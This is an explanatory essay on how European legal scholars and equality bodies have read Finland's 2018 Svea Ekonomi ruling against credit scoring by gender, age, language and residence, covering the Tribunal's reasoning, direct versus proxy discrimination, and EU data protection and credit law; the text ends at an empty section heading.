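# How European legal scholars have read Finland's Svea Ekonomi credit-scoring ruling

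## What the Finnish tribunal decided in 2018

On 21 March 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ("the Tribunal") prohibited a consumer lender, Svea Ekonomi, from deciding credit applications with a points score based largely on the applicant's gender, age, first language and place of residence. The Tribunal is a low-threshold judicial body that can forbid discriminatory conduct and back the prohibition with a conditional fine. The case concerned one man's application for credit for an online purchase. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman ("the Ombudsman"), who brought the case, described the outcome to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, as the first legal decision on discrimination in automated credit granting. Equality bodies are public institutions that promote equal treatment and help victims of discrimination.

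Researchers and equality bodies elsewhere in Europe have since cited the ruling, mostly in passing. They disagree about how far equality law reaches automated decisions, whether the case concerned data that were only proxies for characteristics such as ethnic origin, and whether a lender may judge a person by statistics about groups. The answers depend on details of the facts and reasoning that brief citations tend to omit. Sargeant and Magnusson (2024) analyse the ruling most closely in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, quoting the Tribunal's English text and going through its treatment of each input.

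### The refusal and the complaint

In July 2015 a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties living in a sparsely populated rural area tried to buy building materials online on credit. Svea Ekonomi refused him. He had no payment defaults in the lender's own records or in the credit data register, and he asked for the reasons for the refusal.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, reports in *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* that the lender first replied that it did not have to justify its decision. The lender then said that the refusal followed a rating from a credit scoring service, which used statistical methods to combine data from various databases. It conceded that such services do not consider the individual's own creditworthiness and agreed that this might seem unfair to an applicant.

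The man complained to the Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year. (The Data Protection Ombudsman, a separate authority, made its own order against the same company in 2019.) By February 2017 the Ombudsman was asking publicly whether a lender may refuse credit because of where the applicant lives. She told the Finnish news service MTV Uutiset that the lender had said it made no individual assessment and relied solely on a statistical estimate of solvency in the applicant's area. Pasi Väre, the company's country manager, denied this. He said that Svea Ekonomi always assessed the individual, that the statistical forecast was only part of the process, and that poor communication with the customer might explain the misunderstanding. Erik Sirén, who headed a Finnish advice bureau for insurance and finance, told the same outlet that consumer protection law requires a lender to check, before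 any agreement, whether the consumer can meet its terms. He said he had never heard of a procedure like the one the Ombudsman described.

After attempts at reconciliation failed, the case went to the Tribunal on broader grounds. In a report submitted to the Finnish Parliament while the case was pending, the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman (2018) still put place of residence first but added age, gender and language. She argued that together these grounds raised a presumption of multiple discrimination, meaning discrimination on two or more grounds, separately or in combination. She also thought that each ground looked discriminatory by itself.

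### How the score worked

The loan was for an online purchase, which according to Sargeant and Magnusson made detailed questions and background checks difficult or even impossible. The lender based its decision on its own records, the credit data file and a score. Neither the records nor the file showed any defaults by this man, so the decision depended on his score.

Credit scoring gives an applicant points that estimate the chance of repayment and compares the total with a pass mark. In the Svea Ekonomi case, the points came from population statistics. The higher the percentage of people with bad credit records in a group, such as men or Finnish speakers, the fewer points its members received. Men default more often than women, so they scored lower, and Finnish speakers scored lower than Swedish speakers. The applicant's rural address also counted against him. The application did not require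 him to state his income or financial situation, and nobody asked about them.

The applicant would have passed if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker; either change alone would have been enough. AlgorithmWatch is less definite about residence, although the complaint began with that issue. It reports that he fared worse than someone in a more urban area would have, but not whether a city address alone would have been enough for him to pass.

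Economists and lawyers call this reasoning statistical discrimination. It means judging a person by the average behaviour of a group they belong to, usually because better information about that person is missing or costs money to get. It can happen without hostility to the group, and even when the averages are accurate.

Accounts differ on whose score it was. AlgorithmWatch attributes the scoring system to an external service provider, while Sargeant and Magnusson call it the company's internal system. Since they work from the Tribunal's text, theirs is probably the better guide, although a system that the lender bought in and ran itself would fit both descriptions. Nothing in the reported reasoning turns on the point. (One passage of their paper also lists race among the inputs where it should have gender, as their later discussion of the same inputs makes clear.)

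The score was a points system based on population percentages, and none of these accounts describes it as machine learning. Sargeant and Magnusson make their own connection to machine learning by using the case to illustrate a framework for such models. When the Ombudsman, Kirsi Pimiä, commented on the ruling, she mentioned artificial intelligence only as one of the quick and inexpensive tools that firms should not use in a discriminatory way.

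### The statutes

Finland's present *Non-discrimination Act* (2014), available in English from the Ministry of Justice, came into force at the start of 2015, about half a year before the refusal. Section 8 forbids discrimination on several protected grounds, including age, origin, nationality, language, religion, state of health and disability, and ends the list with "other personal characteristics". Residence is not named, so it is protected only if it counts as one of these other characteristics.

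Section 3 of the Non-Discrimination Act leaves gender discrimination to a separate statute, the 1986 Act on Equality between Women and Men. The Tribunal oversees both Acts and applied both in this case. Finland's data protection authority confirms this in *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), a press release that the European Data Protection Board republished. The release also gives the decision's number, 216/2017, and its exact date, 21 March 2018, whereas AlgorithmWatch's report gives only "April 2018". The division between the statutes is not absolute, because the Non-Discrimination Act can apply to multiple discrimination in which gender is one of the grounds, as Sargeant and Magnusson note in an appendix.

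European Union law alone would have covered less of the case. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) describes the main directives, which are one on racial and ethnic origin that applies in many contexts, one on gender in the supply of goods and services, and two that apply only to employment and include the EU rule on age. Member states may adopt stricter rules, as Finland has done. The Finnish Act, rather than these directives, protects shoppers seeking credit from being scored by age, or by residence as such.

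The Act distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination, under section 10, means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a personal characteristic, for example by awarding fewer points to men. Indirect discrimination, under section 13, arises when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. The Ombudsman saw both in the use of addresses. According to MTV Uutiset, she warned in 2017 that unequal treatment by residence would also open the way to indirect discrimination on grounds such as ethnic origin. An address that works like this is a proxy, meaning data that stands in for a protected ground because the two are correlated.

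Equinet described the finding as "multiple discrimination" in its summary and as "direct multiple discrimination" in a later notice, *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021).

In Finland, unequal treatment on a protected ground can be lawful, even when it is direct. Section 11 allows it to be justified in two ways. The first requires a basis in legislation, an otherwise acceptable objective and proportionate means. The second needs no basis in legislation, but the aim must be acceptable in terms of basic and human rights, and it cannot justify different treatment on the ground of ethnic origin. English law, by contrast, generally does not allow direct discrimination to be justified. This limits how far the Finnish reasoning can serve as a model for Britain, which is the main use Sargeant and Magnusson have in mind.

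### The Tribunal's reasoning

Svea Ekonomi relied on the first route, in wording close to the statute's, and the Tribunal partly agreed. It accepted that providing credit is a for-profit business, and that investigating creditworthiness has a basis in law and an acceptable objective under section 11.

The defence then failed on the definition of a creditworthiness investigation. In the passage that Sargeant and Magnusson quote, the Tribunal defined it as "the assessment of an individual's credit behaviour, credit history, income level and assets". A decision that rests solely on applying a probability model of other people's behaviour to the applicant does not meet that definition. The lender should have considered factors such as income, expenditure, debts, assets, guarantees and the type of employment contract. In this case, individual assessment means judging creditworthiness from the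 applicant's own finances and payment history.

This argument is stronger than a complaint about accuracy, because if the lawful aim is to find out about the individual applicant, a score made only of group averages fails that aim even when every average is correct. The importance of the word "solely" is less clear. AlgorithmWatch takes the ruling to mean that a lender may still calculate a score for someone without a credit history, provided it does not base its decision on the score alone. Pimiä described the limit slightly differently, telling MTV Uutiset after the ruling that asking an applicant's gender is not a problem in itself, but that the credit decision must not rest mainly on protected grounds.

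The Tribunal also took the four inputs one at a time, and it had a different reason for rejecting each.

EU law prohibits the use of gender as an actuarial factor in financial services, so the fact that men default more often did not justify using it in credit scoring. Sargeant and Magnusson trace this rule to the EU Court of Justice's 2011 judgment in the *Test-Achats* case, which concerned insurance.

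The Tribunal was more accommodating on age. It rejected the way this lender had used age, but acknowledged that age might be a legitimate factor in assessing young people with a limited credit history.

The Tribunal objected to scoring by first language because it "will result, de facto, in the segregation on ethnic lines", and it found no compelling argument for this that was acceptable under the system of fundamental rights. The evidence showed that Finnish speakers ranked below Swedish speakers, and that ethnic minorities with another official first language were in a worse position. The complainant belonged to Finland's language majority, so the reasoning about language applied well beyond his own case. The reasoning is also consistent with the exclusion of ethnic origin from the second route in section 11, though Sargeant and Magnusson do not report that the Tribunal relied on that exclusion.

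The tribunal rejected the lender's use of place of residence because the lender had offered no empirical evidence that general data about homes in an area "would prove anything of the loan repayment capacity of an individual resident". AlgorithmWatch gives a broader version, in which nobody's ability to repay can be deduced from place of residence, even with statistical methods. Under the quoted wording, but not under AlgorithmWatch's version, another lender could try again with better data. The quoted wording is safer to rely on, and it fits the burden of proof in section 28, which requires the other side to rebut a presumption of discrimination once the facts support one.

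Sargeant and Magnusson reduce the decision to two cumulative tests: a factor must be factually relevant to repayment, and the law must permit its use. This scheme is useful but simplifies the decision somewhat. Residence failed the first test and gender the second, while the objection to language was based mostly on fundamental rights.

### The order and what followed

The Tribunal prohibited Svea Ekonomi from continuing or repeating the practice and set a conditional fine of EUR 100,000, which the company would have to pay only if it failed to comply within six months of receiving the decision. The fine was meant to secure future compliance rather than to punish the 2015 refusal, although Equinet notes that the amount also reflected the seriousness of the discrimination.

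The order also brought the applicant no compensation. Under sections 23 and 26 of the Act, a victim must claim compensation in a district court within two years of the discriminatory act. The refusal was in July 2015, so that period ended in the summer of 2017, months before the Tribunal decided. Unless he had sued separately, the applicant won only a prohibition.

Väre told MTV Uutiset that the company would appeal to the administrative court, and objected that the whole industry used such scoring. Pimiä believed it would be the first time such a court had considered this possibly discriminatory use of statistics. But the company did not appeal, so the decision became final, and no higher court has reviewed the Tribunal's reasoning.

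## How far equality law reaches automated decisions

Equality bodies treat the Svea Ekonomi ruling as evidence that existing law can stop a discriminatory automated system. In the same year as the ruling, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) argued that the law leaves gaps, in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, written for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the score openly used gender and language, which made it easy to challenge under equality law, and Finnish law covered more of the score's inputs than EU law required.

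### The equality bodies' reading

In the statement that Equinet published after the ruling, Pimiä said that, as far as her office knew, other creditors also scored applicants as Svea Ekonomi had, without assessing each person's solvency. She expected them to review their own methods critically in light of the decision. Her office planned to enforce existing law by examining whether other consumer lenders were acting lawfully and by working more closely with the authorities that supervise them. She did not ask for new legislation.

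AlgorithmWatch reported in January 2019 that European equality bodies had taken great interest in the decision as a reference case for future disputes. According to the article, the Ombudsman's office said that automation is not a problem in itself, and that a lender may use an automated system to assess creditworthiness if it selects customers without discriminating and does not give statistical data more weight than individual factors. The condition on statistical data is stricter than the Tribunal's quoted wording, which concerned a decision based solely on other people's behaviour. The company's country manager, by contrast, held that no outside body should be able to define a lender's credit criteria.

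In *Regulating for an Equal AI*, a report commissioned by Equinet, the British barristers Allen and Masters (2020) found no European law aimed specifically at discriminatory AI systems. But they pointed to a well-established framework of equality law, and had no doubt that such systems would sometimes infringe it. Their simplest example is a British gym whose computer used members' titles to decide which changing room each could enter. It treated "Doctor" as a male title, so a female doctor could not get into the women's changing room. This is direct sex discrimination even though the software was basic, and Svea Ekonomi's points system was comparably simple.

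The Finnish ruling plays only a small part in Allen and Masters's argument. They give it one paragraph in an appendix on litigation, with the outcome but not the reasoning. The appendix also describes two other European cases, and in neither did a court find that discrimination had occurred, which helps to explain the interest in the Finnish one. In 2019 an English court saw no firm evidence that South Wales Police's facial recognition software discriminated indirectly, so it rejected a complaint that the force had not properly considered whether it might. Allen and Masters object that the evidence was missing because the system was opaque. The Court of Appeal upheld the complaint in August 2020, after their report appeared, but did not find that the software was biased. In February 2020 a Dutch court relied on the right to private life to rule against SyRI, a government system for profiling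 possible benefit fraud. It acknowledged a risk of discrimination but did not find that any had occurred.

Of the three cases, only the Finnish one ended in a finding of discrimination, probably because the Tribunal knew what went into the score and what would have changed the result. The English and Dutch courts did not have comparable information. The ruling therefore supports the equality bodies' view most strongly for systems whose inputs an investigator can obtain and understand.

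According to Allen and Masters, the Ombudsman then recommended that Finland's Financial Supervisory Authority evaluate financial institutions' credit scoring for discrimination, and proposed that the two bodies cooperate more closely. They do not report how the Authority responded, so their account is evidence that she tried to extend the ruling's effect, but not that lending practice changed.

Their survey of equality bodies, which thirty organisations answered between July and September 2019, also gives reasons for caution. Members of the public rarely complained to these bodies directly about AI, which Allen and Masters attribute to a lack of transparency about its use. Many of the bodies worried that they lacked the technical expertise and resources to deal with algorithmic discrimination, and only about half were actively considering working on it with other national organisations. *The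 role of European equality bodies to address algorithmic discrimination* takes up two of the report's recommendations, that equality bodies need guidance on applying existing law to AI and that they should check whether their mandates give them adequate powers. So even people who think the law is largely sufficient doubt that anyone is able to use it often.

In July 2021 Equinet published a presentation of the case with Robin Harms, a senior adviser to the Ombudsman. Much of the other commentary on the ruling as equality law likewise comes from the office that brought the case. Pimiä made the 2018 statement, AlgorithmWatch relayed her office's position, and Allen and Masters took their account of the follow-up from the Equinet survey. These sources are better evidence of how the winning party understood the ruling than of agreement among independent lawyers.

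### The gaps that Zuiderveen Borgesius describes

Zuiderveen Borgesius discusses automated loan refusals in some detail, but he does not mention the Finnish ruling in his text or footnotes, or list the Tribunal in his bibliography. The omission is not very surprising, since AlgorithmWatch still described the case in 2019 as not well known outside Finland. Despite its date and subject, his study therefore does not show how scholars received the case. His argument was not a reply to the equality bodies, and readers who apply it to Svea Ekonomi are making that connection themselves.

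He accepts that equality law prohibits many discriminatory effects of AI, mainly through the concept of indirect discrimination. His first concern is that victims may not know they have been discriminated against. If a bank's website automatically turns down a loan application, the customer does not see why, or whether the bank's system rejects a disproportionate percentage of women, for example. Knowing that a computer made the decision would not help the customer much.

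The Finnish applicant had only the lender's evasive answers to go on, so he could hardly have shown that his gender and language were why he was refused the loan. That took an Ombudsman with time to investigate. This fits Zuiderveen Borgesius's recommendation that states give equality bodies adequate funding and sufficient powers of investigation and enforcement. He also cites research suggesting that investigators can often find problems by observing a system's inputs and outputs, which was enough in the Finnish case because the scoring system was so simple.

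He also argues that indirect discrimination is hard to prove. Someone alleging it must first show the disproportionate effect, often with statistics that only the other side holds. Even then the organisation can try to justify its rule, and the result depends on all the circumstances, so it is often unclear in advance whether a practice is lawful. The Finnish case hardly tests this objection, because gender and language were inputs to the score and the Ombudsman did not need to infer their influence from a pattern of refusals. She might have faced this difficulty with a lender that used only shopping data.

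Zuiderveen Borgesius's last objection is that an AI system may sort people into new classes that match no protected ground. For example, an online shop might find that users of a certain web browser will pay more, and raise its prices for them. Most equality statutes do not cover this unless browser choice is a proxy for something like ethnic origin. Yet such practices can be unfair, for instance if they make poor people pay more. He cites research on American online shops that charged customers in the countryside more than those in large cities, where competitors were close by. Rural customers were poorer on average, but financial status is not normally a protected ground.

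That example is close to the Finnish case, where national law made a difference. The Tribunal counted the applicant's rural address among the grounds of discrimination. Under a statute with a closed list of grounds, his address would have counted only as a proxy for a listed characteristic. Finland's open list narrows this gap in protection but probably does not close it, because living in the countryside is easier to describe as a "personal characteristic" than using a particular browser.

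### Which grounds EU law covered

The EU's equality directives set minimum standards, and in consumer credit they prohibit only discrimination based on sex or on racial or ethnic origin. The four inputs to the score therefore differed greatly in legal status when the lender refused the applicant in 2015.

| Input to the score | EU equality directives | Finnish law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | Protected | Protected under the Act on Equality between Women and Men |
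| Age | Protected in employment only | Named in the Non-Discrimination Act |
| First language | Relevant only through a link with ethnic origin | Named in the Non-Discrimination Act |
| Place of residence | Relevant only through a link with ethnic origin | Protected only as an "other personal characteristic" |

Finland's open-ended wording thus added only residence, since a closed list with the same entries would still have covered age and language. Allen and Masters warn against assuming that the EU minimum reflects national law, because many states protect more grounds in goods and services. They list Finland, Estonia, the Netherlands and Poland among the states whose constitutions have open-ended provisions against discrimination. The European Convention on Human Rights also has an open list, ending in "other status". But as Zuiderveen Borgesius points out, the Convention does not directly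 regulate discrimination in the private sector, so it would have been of limited use against a lender.

The minimum protection in EU equality law might have been enough for this applicant, because it already ruled out the use of gender, but it covered much less of the scoring method. A tribunal in a country with no wider protection could have found in his favour on the ground of gender alone. The lender could then have removed gender from the score and kept the rest. The directives would still not have covered age, and a challenge to the use of language or residence would have required proof of a connection with ethnic origin.

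This limits the ruling's value as a precedent elsewhere in Europe. It is good evidence that equality law applies to automated decisions, but whether a particular input is lawful depends on each country's list of protected grounds.

### Data protection law and the same lender

Zuiderveen Borgesius saw data protection law as the other main tool against discriminatory AI. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. It allows them in some cases, such as when they are necessary for a contract, but the person can then ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. The GDPR also requires organisations to give meaningful information about the logic involved. In 2018 he thought it was too early to judge the effect of these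 rules, because the provision that preceded Article 22 had hardly been applied.

Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman soon applied them to Svea Ekonomi. According to the press release that the EDPB published in April 2019, one of two cases began when an individual complained about the data the company used to assess creditworthiness. The company had applied a categorical upper age limit. The Ombudsman found this unacceptable under the Finnish Credit Information Act because age alone does not describe a person's solvency or willingness to pay. The company said its automatic processing had not considered the applicant's financial position.

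The Data Protection Ombudsman classed the online credit service as automated decision-making under Article 22. He ordered the company to change its processing and to tell the complainant the logic it had used, the role of that logic in the decision and the consequences. His office also opened a second case on its own initiative, in which he found that the company's general notices explained the logic too poorly for applicants to understand the grounds for a decision. Svea Ekonomi did not challenge the order.

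This complaint was probably not from the man in the 2018 case, who was in his thirties and unlikely to be affected by an upper age limit. The release gives no date for the refusal, so the order does not show that the company had ignored the Tribunal. But a second authority had objected to the same lack of individual assessment under different legislation. Its order also gave the complainant a right to an explanation from the lender, which the Tribunal's prohibition had not been designed to provide.

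Two judgments of the EU Court of Justice have since strengthened that right. The *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 concerned a German credit agency that sold scores to lenders. The Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender draws strongly on it. If the Finnish score did come from an outside provider, that provider could not now avoid Article 22 just because the lender formally made the decision.

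The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment of February 2025 arose when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. In Svea Ekonomi, such an explanation could have shown the applicant at the outset that he would have passed the credit check if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. This largely answers Zuiderveen Borgesius's first objection for people who ask for an explanation, but it does less for those who never suspect discrimination.

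### New rules on credit and AI

Zuiderveen Borgesius doubted that one set of rules could suit all uses of AI, and proposed examining each sector separately. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive 2023/2225 sets rules for one such sector, lending, although it is not limited to automated decisions. Member states had to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. Article 6 forbids conditions for obtaining credit that discriminate on grounds of nationality, place of residence or anything listed in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, ethnic origin, language or age.

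On paper, Article 6 fills most of the gap in the older directives. Residence is the least certain of the four inputs, because Article 6 mentions it beside nationality and may chiefly concern people who live in another member state. It may not protect a rural Finn against a Finnish lender that prefers city addresses. Article 6 also permits different conditions of access to credit where objective criteria duly justify them, so a lender could still try to defend the use of age with default statistics.

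Article 18 would then require such a lender to base its creditworthiness assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances. The directive thus makes explicit a requirement that the Tribunal had to derive from the meaning of a creditworthiness investigation. If the assessment involves automated processing, the consumer can also demand an explanation, human intervention and a review. These rights apply even when the decision is not solely automated, so they avoid one of the limits of Article 22.

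The EU's AI Act would probably have added less. It classes AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, which brings duties on data quality and human oversight, among others. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The Act also gives equality bodies access to documentation about high-risk systems. Equinet has published a guide for these bodies, *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024), which the German equality body financed.

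All this applies only to software that meets the Act's definition of AI. Xenidis (2025), in *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe*, points out that some automated systems lack the necessary autonomy and adaptiveness, and rule-based systems can still discriminate. She wrote the report for the Council of Europe in collaboration with equality bodies, including the Finnish Ombudsman. It mainly covers public administration, but the distinction matters for lenders too. If people set the points for gender, age, language and residence in advance from population percentages, the score may have been too simple to count as AI. An applicant facing the same system today would then have to rely on equality, credit and data protection law.

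## Whether the case was about proxies or open use of protected grounds

Giving men fewer points is direct discrimination under EU law, and a lender can justify it only under a few exceptions written into the legislation. Giving fewer points to a postcode where many members of a minority live is usually indirect discrimination, which is much easier to justify. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues point out in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) that the classification therefore affects who bears the burden of inequality.

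Svea Ekonomi's score openly used gender, age and language, but it also used addresses. The Tribunal's decision is better read as one about direct discrimination, although some of the arguments about language and residence concerned proxies.

### The reading as direct discrimination

*Regulating the Black Box* (Haipola 2019), a master's thesis in law at the University of Turku, reports, like Equinet, that the Tribunal found direct discrimination. It quotes the Tribunal as saying that the lender had relied on prohibited grounds "such as gender, first language, age and place of residence" and, because of them, had assumed that the applicant was less creditworthy than he would have been with other characteristics.

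This closely follows the statutory definition of direct discrimination. The required comparison was easy to make because an otherwise identical woman would have passed.

Direct discrimination requires no hostile motive in EU or UK law, and it can occur even where the groups actually differ in risk. The lender could therefore use the statistics on loan defaults behind the points only to try to justify the discrimination.

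### The case for a proxy reading

Confusing two meanings of "proxy" makes Svea Ekonomi look more like a proxy case than it was. To an economist, gender can be a proxy for whether an applicant will repay, while in discrimination law a proxy stands in for the protected ground itself. Gender was a proxy in Svea Ekonomi's score only in the economic sense.

Residence and language give the proxy reading better support. If an address predicts default, it must do so through something else, such as local incomes, property values or the area's ethnic composition. The language scores put ethnic minorities at the greatest disadvantage.

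It is unclear whether the Tribunal itself adopted the argument about ethnic origin. Sargeant and Magnusson say the Tribunal stated that scoring by language leads to segregation on ethnic lines. Haipola attributes the same point to the Ombudsman's petition and cites the pages of the decision that summarise it. Her attribution is more specific, and the reasoning she quotes from a later page does not mention ethnic origin. The Tribunal may have repeated the argument elsewhere, but if only the Ombudsman made it, the proxy reading is weaker.

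The Tribunal could treat language and residence as prohibited grounds in their own right, so it did not need a theory of proxies to rule against the lender.

### Exact and partial proxies

Direct discrimination can still occur when gender is deleted from an application form. EU and UK courts find direct discrimination where a decision depends on an exact proxy, meaning a criterion that corresponds exactly to a protected characteristic or is inseparable from it. Pregnancy is the standard example for sex. The British state pension age was another when it was 60 for women and 65 for men. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords held that a council had directly discriminated by using that age to decide who could swim for free.

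Partial proxies usually fall under indirect discrimination. Weerts and colleagues give the example of the Greek police's minimum height requirement of 1.70 metres, which the EU Court of Justice considered in *Kalliri*. The rule excluded most women but also some men, and it did not refer to sex, so the Court treated it as potentially indirect discrimination.

First language is at most a partial proxy for ethnic origin, and an address is usually a weaker one. EU case law makes it hard to rely on even a fairly strong link. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender had asked a customer born in Bosnia for extra identification. The Court of Justice held that country of birth alone does not justify presuming that someone belongs to a particular ethnic group, because ethnic origin depends on several factors. Xenidis (2021), in *Tuning EU equality law to algorithmic discrimination*, objects that the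 Court disregarded the customer's surname and nationality at birth. She adds that it is unclear how strong the link between a piece of data and a protected ground must be. A claimant relying on EU law alone could therefore not be sure that first language is linked closely enough to ethnic origin.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a lender gives women 10 points and men 5, and Swedish speakers 10 and Finnish speakers 5. The pass mark is 15. A Finnish-speaking man gets 10 points and fails, while a Finnish-speaking woman and a Swedish-speaking man each get 15 and pass.

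The lender then deletes gender and language from its model. The new model refuses everyone in an inland postcode and accepts everyone in a coastal one. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 500 from each postcode.

| Applicants (invented) | Inland | Coast | Refusals under points table | Refusals under postcode model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finnish-speaking men | 450 | 50 | 500 | 450 |
| Finnish-speaking women | 30 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
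| Swedish speakers | 20 | 430 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Each method refuses 500 people, and 450 of them are the same. The overlap is this large partly because the example includes only 50 Finnish-speaking women. Men and women mostly live in the same places, so a postcode can reproduce a language score much better than a gender score.

A Finnish-speaking man scored under the points table has a claim of direct discrimination. He must show that gender or language was a reason for the less favourable treatment. He can show this from the table, so he does not need statistics about other refusals.

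Under the postcode model, the applicant would normally have to prove indirect discrimination by showing that a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The model refuses 480 of the 550 Finnish speakers (87%) but only 20 of the 450 Swedish speakers (4%). If he can get these figures, they should be enough to require a justification from the lender. The lender could argue that postcodes predict default, but it would still have to explain why it needed them when it could have asked about income and debts.

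In Finland the applicant might have a simpler argument, that refusing him credit because of his address was direct discrimination based on residence, as the Tribunal's list of prohibited grounds suggests. The same model could therefore discriminate directly in Finland but only indirectly in a country that does not protect residence.

Zuiderveen Borgesius gives a similar example involving race instead of language. A bank's AI system learns from past loans that people in certain postcodes often default, and the bank refuses new applicants who live there. If many of those applicants share a racial origin, the apparently neutral rule puts that group at a disadvantage. The bank may not have intended this or even noticed it.

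Haipola thinks proving such a case would require a comparison with people of another ethnic group in the same neighbourhood. This seems the wrong comparison, because the lender in the invented example refuses Swedish speakers in the inland postcode too. Comparing neighbours would show only that it applied its rule consistently, while comparing the two language groups across all applicants would show the disadvantage. Sargeant and Magnusson also note that UK law does not require a claimant to prove why a rule disadvantages the group.

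The inland Swedish speakers might also have a claim. In *CHEZ* (2015), the Court of Justice accepted that people outside a protected group can sue if they suffer the same disadvantage alongside its members. Haipola makes a similar point about residents whom a lender refuses because of their neighbours' ethnic origin.

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, also deals with statistical evidence. As Weerts and colleagues summarise it, EU discrimination law depends too much on context to automate the legal test, but a suitable statistical measure can still help courts. The measure Wachter and colleagues propose compares a group's share of the refusals with its share of the acceptances, after taking account of legitimate factors. In the invented example, Finnish speakers make up 96% of the people refused and 14% of those accepted. A court would then want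 to know whether the gap remained among people with similar incomes.

### The debate about direct discrimination by algorithms

Lawyers writing about algorithms have mostly concentrated on indirect discrimination. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2023) argue that this focus is too narrow, because some biases in widely used algorithms may be direct discrimination. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), the same three scholars and Hilde Weerts set out a framework for challenging inherently discriminatory algorithms under EU law. They stress that the classification matters in practice because defendants generally cannot offer an objective justification for direct discrimination.

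Svea Ekonomi supports the general claim that an automated decision can discriminate directly. But it is an easy example, because someone had put gender and language into the score. It does little to settle the harder case of a model that never receives a person's gender but learns to identify it almost perfectly from other data. A court would then have to decide whether an almost perfect proxy counts as an exact one, which the Finnish Tribunal had no reason to consider.

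The distinction also affects how developers try to comply with the law. Sargeant and Magnusson criticise computer scientists who recommend deleting protected attributes, advice they trace to a formalistic approach in American law. In the UK, deleting these attributes does not prevent a direct discrimination claim if an exact proxy remains, and it may make the model less accurate. UK law does not generally forbid a developer to know or consider someone's gender, but gender must not become a reason for treating that person less favourably.

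### Why the Finnish result does not transfer directly

The Tribunal classed the treatment as direct discrimination but still considered whether section 11 of the Non-Discrimination Act excused it. In the passage Haipola quotes, the Tribunal rejected the lender's method as disproportionate.

A UK court would generally not reach that question. In the *JFS* case of 2009, about admissions to a Jewish school, Lady Hale said of direct discrimination that "the law admits of no defence", however benign the motives. A British applicant in the same position could therefore win a gender claim at an earlier stage. Adding an individual assessment would not make the lender's practice lawful if men still lost points because of their gender.

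A British lender might do better than Svea Ekonomi did on the other inputs. According to Sargeant and Magnusson, UK law allows financial services to use age to price risk, including the risk that a borrower will not repay. It does not list language or residence as protected grounds, although a claimant may be able to argue that treatment based on language was race discrimination.

Finland could allow a wider defence partly because most of the score's inputs fell outside the EU equality directives. A member state has less freedom to excuse direct discrimination on grounds the directives cover, such as sex.

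### Whether the finding of multiple discrimination helps

According to Equinet, the Ombudsman's case relied partly on the "combined effect" of gender, age and language. The Tribunal found multiple discrimination, which can include intersectional discrimination. In intersectional discrimination, the disadvantage comes from several grounds interacting, and a court may miss it if it examines each ground separately.

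In a legal study of age equality in Finland, HelpAge, an organisation that works for older people's rights, calls the lack of an explicit provision on intersectional discrimination a notable gap. The Finnish government nevertheless considers such discrimination unlawful, and the Tribunal has recognised multiple discrimination by gender and age.

The EU Court of Justice took a narrower view in *Parris* (2016). An Irish pension scheme paid a survivor's pension only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. David Parris could not meet this condition with his male partner because Ireland did not recognise same-sex partnerships until after he turned 60. The Court found no discrimination based on sexual orientation alone or age alone, and held that combining the two grounds could not create a new category of discrimination.

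Xenidis argues that this approach leaves subgroups unprotected. She proposes building on the references to multiple discrimination in the preambles to the EU's race and employment equality directives. A claimant could then raise a presumption of discrimination from a combination of grounds, even if no single ground was enough. Her discussion draws on EU cases and does not mention the Finnish ruling. The EU's 2023 pay transparency directive has since defined intersectional discrimination, but it covers pay, not credit.

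The Svea Ekonomi applicant would probably not have needed this change in EU law. Every man received fewer points because he was a man, so the applicant could establish sex discrimination by comparing himself with an otherwise identical woman, without relying on any other ground. His case resembles *Parris* only at first sight, because the lender did not refuse all men or all Finnish speakers.

Combined grounds matter more when a claimant has to prove indirect discrimination from group statistics. A model based on shopping data might mainly refuse older women from one ethnic minority, while its refusal rates for women, older people and the minority as a whole look ordinary. A court following *Parris* could dismiss a claim from one of these women. The Finnish ruling would give her limited help, because Svea Ekonomi had used each ground openly and each could support a finding of discrimination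 by itself.

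## Whether a lender may judge a person by group statistics

The Tribunal rejected Svea Ekonomi's defence because the lender had not assessed the applicant individually. The ruling can be read narrowly, as prohibiting scores built from protected grounds such as gender and language. It can also be read as prohibiting any credit decision based solely on how other people have behaved, whatever data the lender uses. Only the broader reading would prevent a lender from deciding solely on a score based on, say, the applicant's phone.

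### What individual assessment requires

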